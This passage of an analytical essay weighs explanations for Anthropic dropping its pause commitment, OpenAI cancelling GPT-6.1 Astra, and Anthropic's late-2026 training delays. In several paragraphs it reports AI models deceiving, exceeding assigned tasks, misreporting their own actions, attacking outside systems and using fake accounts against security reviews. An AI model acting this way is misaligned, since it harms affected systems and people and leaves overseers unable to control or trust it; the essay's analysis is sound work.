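
The two clauses are straw-in-the-wind evidence that competition affects safety policies across the industry. They would be stronger evidence if the companies had written them independently, but OpenAI could easily have read Anthropic's version first.

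OpenAI would consider relaxing its requirements only after a competitor released a dangerous system, and it kept them in the meantime. Anthropic had a similar exception until February 2026, when it dropped its general commitment to pause before the exception applied. Competition alone does not seem to explain that decision, since it would have given OpenAI much the same reason to drop its requirements. Anthropic may have acted differently because it expected to be unable to meet its own future security requirements, but the companies also differed in their leaders, finances and policies.

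### How the explanations fit together

The explanation that best fits the evidence is that Anthropic dropped the commitment because its safeguards were not ready and it faced competition. Its leaders expected that a model might soon need protection the company could not provide. The old policy would then have required a pause, and they expected competitors to continue. They decided that pausing would do too much harm, either to the company or to its influence on AI safety.

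These causes are compatible. If the safeguards had been ready, Anthropic could have kept its promise without pausing, however strong its competitors were. The appendix suggests that competition was also necessary. Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors are careful, and in those situations a delay would do least to help a careless competitor. Anthropic may have added these promises partly for appearances, but it is hard to explain why it chose those situations if competition played no part.

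The strongest single explanation for Anthropic's decision is that its safeguards were not ready. It fits the timing, Karnofsky's admission of pressure, and Anthropic's decision to act before its existing exception applied. Competition is a close second. It explains the appendix and Kaplan's remarks, but Anthropic already had an exception for careless competitors and had faced strong competition for years.

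Ambiguous thresholds rank third among the explanations. They were a real difficulty and probably explain why Anthropic replaced lists of future safeguards with broader arguments about risk. But they would not have made the pause commitment so burdensome if the next set of safeguards had been easy to introduce.

Investors rank fourth, but with much less confidence because almost none of the relevant evidence is public. When someone suggested that the commitments had helped Anthropic raise money from safety-conscious investors, Thomas declined to discuss internal fundraising. His refusal is uninformative, since employees rarely discuss fundraising publicly. Investor pressure could also have been one of the ways competition affected the decision.

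Direct government pressure is the weakest explanation, because the defence dispute became important too late to have started the rewrite and nobody has produced evidence of an earlier demand. The lack of federal regulation probably did contribute, since rules that bound every developer would have made a pause less damaging to Anthropic.

### Documents that would change the ranking

The most useful document would be the first written proposal for version 3.0, from around January 2025. If its author mainly described failed attempts to interpret test results, ambiguous thresholds would become a more likely explanation. If the author began with lost customers or a competitor's new model, competition would become a more likely explanation than unready safeguards.

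Anthropic should also have forecasts that a researcher could use to test the explanation that its safeguards were not ready. In version 1.0, Anthropic said it would forecast each model's capabilities internally before training it. A researcher could compare the forecasts from 2025 with the security team's estimates of when stronger protection would be ready. If the team expected to finish before any model reached the next threshold, this explanation would fail a hoop test.

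Board papers and minutes from the months before the decision could show why the directors approved a change that staff had discussed for a year. Messages between Anthropic and its investors would be particularly valuable if they included a request to remove the pause commitment, or an assurance that Anthropic would never use it. If such a message predated the first proposal to drop the commitment, investor pressure would move from fourth place to near the top of the possible explanations.

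Finally, successive drafts could show whether the defence dispute affected the decision. If the near-final draft from November 2025 still contained a general promise to pause, and someone removed it in February 2026 after a meeting with officials, government pressure would become a leading explanation for the most important part of the decision. If that draft already lacked the promise, the dispute could at most have affected when Anthropic published the policy.

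## Why OpenAI and Anthropic held back models in autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model it had planned to launch within weeks. In November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing several steps in the training and release of its new models. Both companies gave safety as the reason, and both had something to gain from looking careful. A company would have made much the same announcement whether it feared what its model might do or mainly wanted to impress regulators, so these decisions are harder to explain than Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February.

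### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and the company confirmed it that day.

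OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it kept to the tasks it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions accurately.

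OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time. Its agents had attacked outside systems, the press had just reported its executives' replies to staff worried about monitoring, and California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the company had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using. In simulations, that model had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, such as using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

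### Three explanations for the cancellation

*The model failed an internal standard.* This explanation has to pass a hoop test, because it can be true only if OpenAI had the bad results before it cancelled the release. It seems to pass, but the only evidence is the company's own account. The test is also easy to pass, since a lab that tests a new model thoroughly will nearly always find a problem. A model can also do worse than its predecessor without failing a standard. To show that this model failed one, a researcher would need to know the pass mark and when OpenAI set it.

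GPT-6 Astra complicates this explanation. OpenAI had released it less than four weeks earlier, even though it behaved worse than its predecessors in the institute's simulations. It may have narrowly passed a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly failed, or OpenAI's tests may have missed what the institute found. The standard may also have risen between the two decisions.

*Outside pressure raised the standard.* This explanation is compatible with the first, because a company under pressure may raise its standard and then find that a model fails it. The dates help narrow down which pressure mattered. According to Jackson, OpenAI had already paused some development over similar concerns by late August, yet still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If pressure made the difference for GPT-6.1 Astra, some of it probably came later in September, when the press report and the state investigation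 came. The institute's report came out too late to have caused the decision, unless OpenAI had seen the findings in advance.

OpenAI could test this explanation by applying the standard it used for GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6 Astra's original results. If GPT-6 Astra also fails, the standard has risen.

*The release had little commercial value.* OpenAI already had a successful new model on sale. GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expenses company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI had also launched two other models, Sol and Luna, the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It did not lose everything it had spent on the cancelled model, because it planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the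 same base model.

However, Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. News of the cancellation came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. The explanation therefore fails a hoop test if it means that the model was worth almost nothing to OpenAI, but not if it means only that OpenAI could tolerate a delay.

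The faults Jain described would also have made the model a worse product, because customers don't want a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done. Managers might have cancelled the release to protect the public, or to avoid selling something that would annoy businesses. The test results and the statement would be the same in either case.

Some people were bound to call the cancellation a publicity stunt. Jackson doubts this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal had reported it, but this doesn't show that the company wanted to keep the decision quiet, because Jain had spoken to the Journal.

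The most plausible explanation is that the model did badly on tests that OpenAI had begun to take more seriously during September. The company's strong position made the decision easier, but there is little sign that it would have cancelled a model with good results. The evidence that OpenAI raised its standard is circumstantial and depends mostly on the contrast with GPT-6 Astra.

### From Anthropic's September essay to its November announcement

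| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower AI development |
| 19 September | Reuters reports that Anthropic may release a new model before listing its shares |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its prospectus |
| 2 November | In an amendment, it warns that it may soon meet a threshold for AI-accelerated research |
| 10 November | In a second amendment, it says it has met the threshold |
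| 19 November | Its shares begin trading |
| 24 November | The shares trade below their offer price |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delays |

Anthropic had already paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that year, after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet specified security criteria before returning to its previous work.

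"We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A week later, three sources told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra. One person said the company was still evaluating the model's safety. Anthropic then released Claude Mythos 5.2, which may or may not have been that model. Its system card is dated 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's listing. Anthropic therefore launched a more capable model just before it sold shares, despite the September essay.

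The threshold concerned AI research that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus and shows how quickly Anthropic's position changed. In the system card written on 9 November, the company said that Mythos 5.2 itself did not appear to have met the threshold. In the 10 November version of the prospectus, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second about the company's research as a whole.

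Anthropic probably did not invent the finding for the listing. In August, it had reported that progress was accelerating by a factor of less than 2. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. But a prospectus is a convenient place to announce such a finding, because investors might see faster progress as a reason to buy, even though safety researchers would see it as a danger.

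Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to delay anything, so the delays were voluntary. However, one of them fits the security research that Anthropic's policy calls for once the threshold is met.

### What Anthropic delayed

News reports of the November announcement differed on what was being delayed. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new models. Fortune's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a delay of at least six weeks in training, although its headline refers to the release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six weeks to the release.

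Amodei's essay, quoted at length by CyberScoop and by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, describes three separate steps:

| Step | Stated purpose | Stated length |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the pretraining of the next model | Protecting its weights and improving its alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Pausing the general release of new frontier models | Improving the software that detects misuse | Until that software is good enough |
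| Limiting staff use of a frontier model | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | While that work continued |

CNN and Fortune were therefore each right about a different step. The six weeks apply only to pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help improve later ones.

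A researcher should explain the three steps separately, because they hurt the company in different ways. Pausing a release stops the company from selling a finished product. Delaying pretraining affects sales only months later, when the model would have been ready. Limiting staff use slows the company's own research.

### Safety, security and reputation

The best evidence about the timing of the training delay comes from the prospectus. On the day of the listing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed a delay in pretraining a new frontier model to protect its weights against theft. This was probably the delay that Amodei announced 11 days later. If so, Anthropic decided on the delay before its shares fell below their offer price, so the fall can't have caused it. The fall could still have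 affected when Amodei published his essay.

Researchers could date the decision more precisely by checking which version of the prospectus first mentioned the delay. If the disclosure refers to an earlier delay, Anthropic has postponed training for security reasons at least twice, which would make security a more credible motive for the second delay.

*Security needs* best explain why Anthropic delayed pretraining in particular. A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as training begins to produce them, so protection has to be ready before training starts. A company that only wanted to look careful could have delayed something else. The prospectus is also better evidence than the essay because it carries more legal risk. But security serves Anthropic's commercial interests as well as the public's. A stolen model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it would also give a competitor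 something that had cost Anthropic many millions of dollars.

*Safety concern* better fits the other two steps, misuse detection and internal monitoring, because they do little to prevent theft. It also fits Anthropic's statement on 10 November that it expected its research to accelerate. The release of Mythos 5.2 that month is slight evidence against it, but Anthropic may have been worried about its next models and not that one, and the system card supports this.

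Amodei denied that an incident had caused the training delay, but his denial leaves open whether a discovery did. On 30 November, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. A company whose models can find such weaknesses has a stronger reason to protect the models' weights, but no public evidence connects the discovery to the delay.

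*Reputation* was clearly a problem for Anthropic that month. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Amodei also had a political audience, since he announced the delays in an essay proposing new AI laws, a few weeks before a new Congress was due to take office.

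In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) comes close to admitting that publicity was part of the purpose of Anthropic's actions, which he calls "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". He also describes a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and other companies copy it to compete for staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic.

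These passages are strong evidence that Anthropic wanted people to notice the delays, but they don't show that it cared only about appearances. A company that sincerely hoped to influence its competitors would also need them to notice. In Zaks's terms, the relation between the safety and reputation explanations is inclusive, because Anthropic may pursue safety partly through its reputation. The narrower explanation, that it wanted to sell shares at a higher price, is weaker. If that were the aim, Amodei would have done better to publish the essay before 19 November, when the company was raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

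### When restraint is a costly signal

A *costly signal* is an action that reveals a quality of whoever takes it, because someone without that quality would find the action too burdensome. The economist Michael Spence's well-known example is education. If able people find a difficult degree easier to complete than others do, employers can use the degree to identify them, even if it teaches nothing useful for the job.

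The same reasoning applies to a lab that holds back a model. Let C be the cost of the delay, R the benefit that managers expect from a better reputation, and S the value they place on making the model safer for its own sake. A purely strategic company and a sincere one would then delay under different conditions:

> Strategic company delays if R > C
>
> Sincere company delays if R + S > C

Suppose a delay costs $750 million. If managers expected a reputational benefit worth $1 billion, both companies would delay, so their motives could not be inferred from the delay. If they expected a benefit of $300 million, the strategic company would not delay, but the sincere company would if it valued the extra safety at more than $450 million. A delay is therefore good evidence of sincerity only when it costs more than the company expected to gain in reputation.

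The $750 million estimate assumes that holding back a finished model for six weeks would cost Anthropic a tenth of its sales over that period. According to the Reuters report, the company's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real figure, and the cost of delaying pretraining is even harder to estimate.

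Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But in the forecasting model used by Lifland's group, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. With research continuing, Anthropic could start training six weeks late but with better methods, and lose much less than six weeks of progress.

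The delay might not even have slowed Anthropic down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. The risk of exposure makes an outright lie less likely, but the delay could still have happened to fall at a convenient time.

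The staff transfers look like a bigger sacrifice. Amodei said that in recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build its models, to safety and security work indefinitely, and that it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have announced the delay without moving them. However, people who train models have less to do while training is on hold, and Anthropic also gave pretraining researchers security work during the summer pause. The transfers will be much better evidence if most of these people are still in their new jobs after training resumes.

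Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does this, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. To judge the claim, a researcher would need a list of every time safety and revenue conflicted, including the times Anthropic chose revenue.

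### What the rise in the share price can show

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November. Even if this means the delay was profitable, it does not show that managers chose to delay for profit. The condition R > C depends on the benefit they expected when they made the decision, which was probably before the shares had begun trading.

The share price isn't good evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), while the Nasdaq rose 1.45%. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, suggests that investors liked the safety measures, but that some bought because the shares had recently been cheap. Shares in cybersecurity companies jumped after the report about cryptography, and the same news may have made Anthropic's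 models look more impressive.

Anthropic's shares were also moving a great deal without any news of a delay. They fell about 9% on 24 November (Moadel, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, 2026) and rose 10.98% on 27 November, the last trading day before the announcement (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). Anyone who had read the prospectus may also have known about the training delay already, so the price could have reflected it before Amodei's essay appeared.

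The little evidence about managers' expectations is mixed. In September, potential investors worried that OpenAI was catching up, so managers had reason to fear that a delay would hurt the share price. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow it down relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, although such warnings are routine. But Reuters reported that investors wanted profits sooner and that Anthropic was discussing how much to spend on new models. Its managers might have thought that investors would welcome a pause in spending.

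### Evidence that would separate the motives

For OpenAI, the most useful documents would be the dated pass marks and the two dated sets of test results. If the company set the pass marks before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and the results arrived before anyone proposed cancelling the release, the first explanation would be much stronger. If managers had already decided to cancel and then asked for results to cite, that explanation would fail a hoop test. A sales forecast from early September would show how much OpenAI thought it was giving up.

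Board minutes could help explain both companies' decisions, especially if they recorded the alternatives directors considered. If Anthropic's directors discussed a security team's warning and considered delays of two, six and twelve weeks, that would support the security explanation. If they mostly discussed how Congress and the company's critics would react, reputation would become the leading explanation. Minutes from before the listing would be better evidence than later ones, because directors of a listed company have more reason to expect lawsuits from shareholders.

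Anthropic's training schedule from October would show whether the company really delayed pretraining and gave something up by doing so. It did if it had reserved computers to start in November and then left them idle or used them for something less valuable, but not if it had always planned to start in January.

The best public test of Anthropic's sincerity may come in January 2027. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Suppose that by then a competitor has released a stronger model and Anthropic's safeguards still aren't ready. A researcher might estimate that a sincere company would extend the delay 70% of the time, and a strategic one 20% of the time. An extension would then multiply the odds that Anthropic is sincere by 3.5, and a decision to resume training would multiply them by 0.30 / 0.80, or about 0.4.

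This test works only if outsiders can find out whether the safeguards are ready. If the safeguards are ready, both kinds of company would resume training, and outsiders would learn nothing from the decision. Anthropic could make the test much more informative by publishing its criteria for readiness before January. Outside evaluators from organisations including METR and SecureBio, who now work inside the company, might then be able to report whether it had met them.
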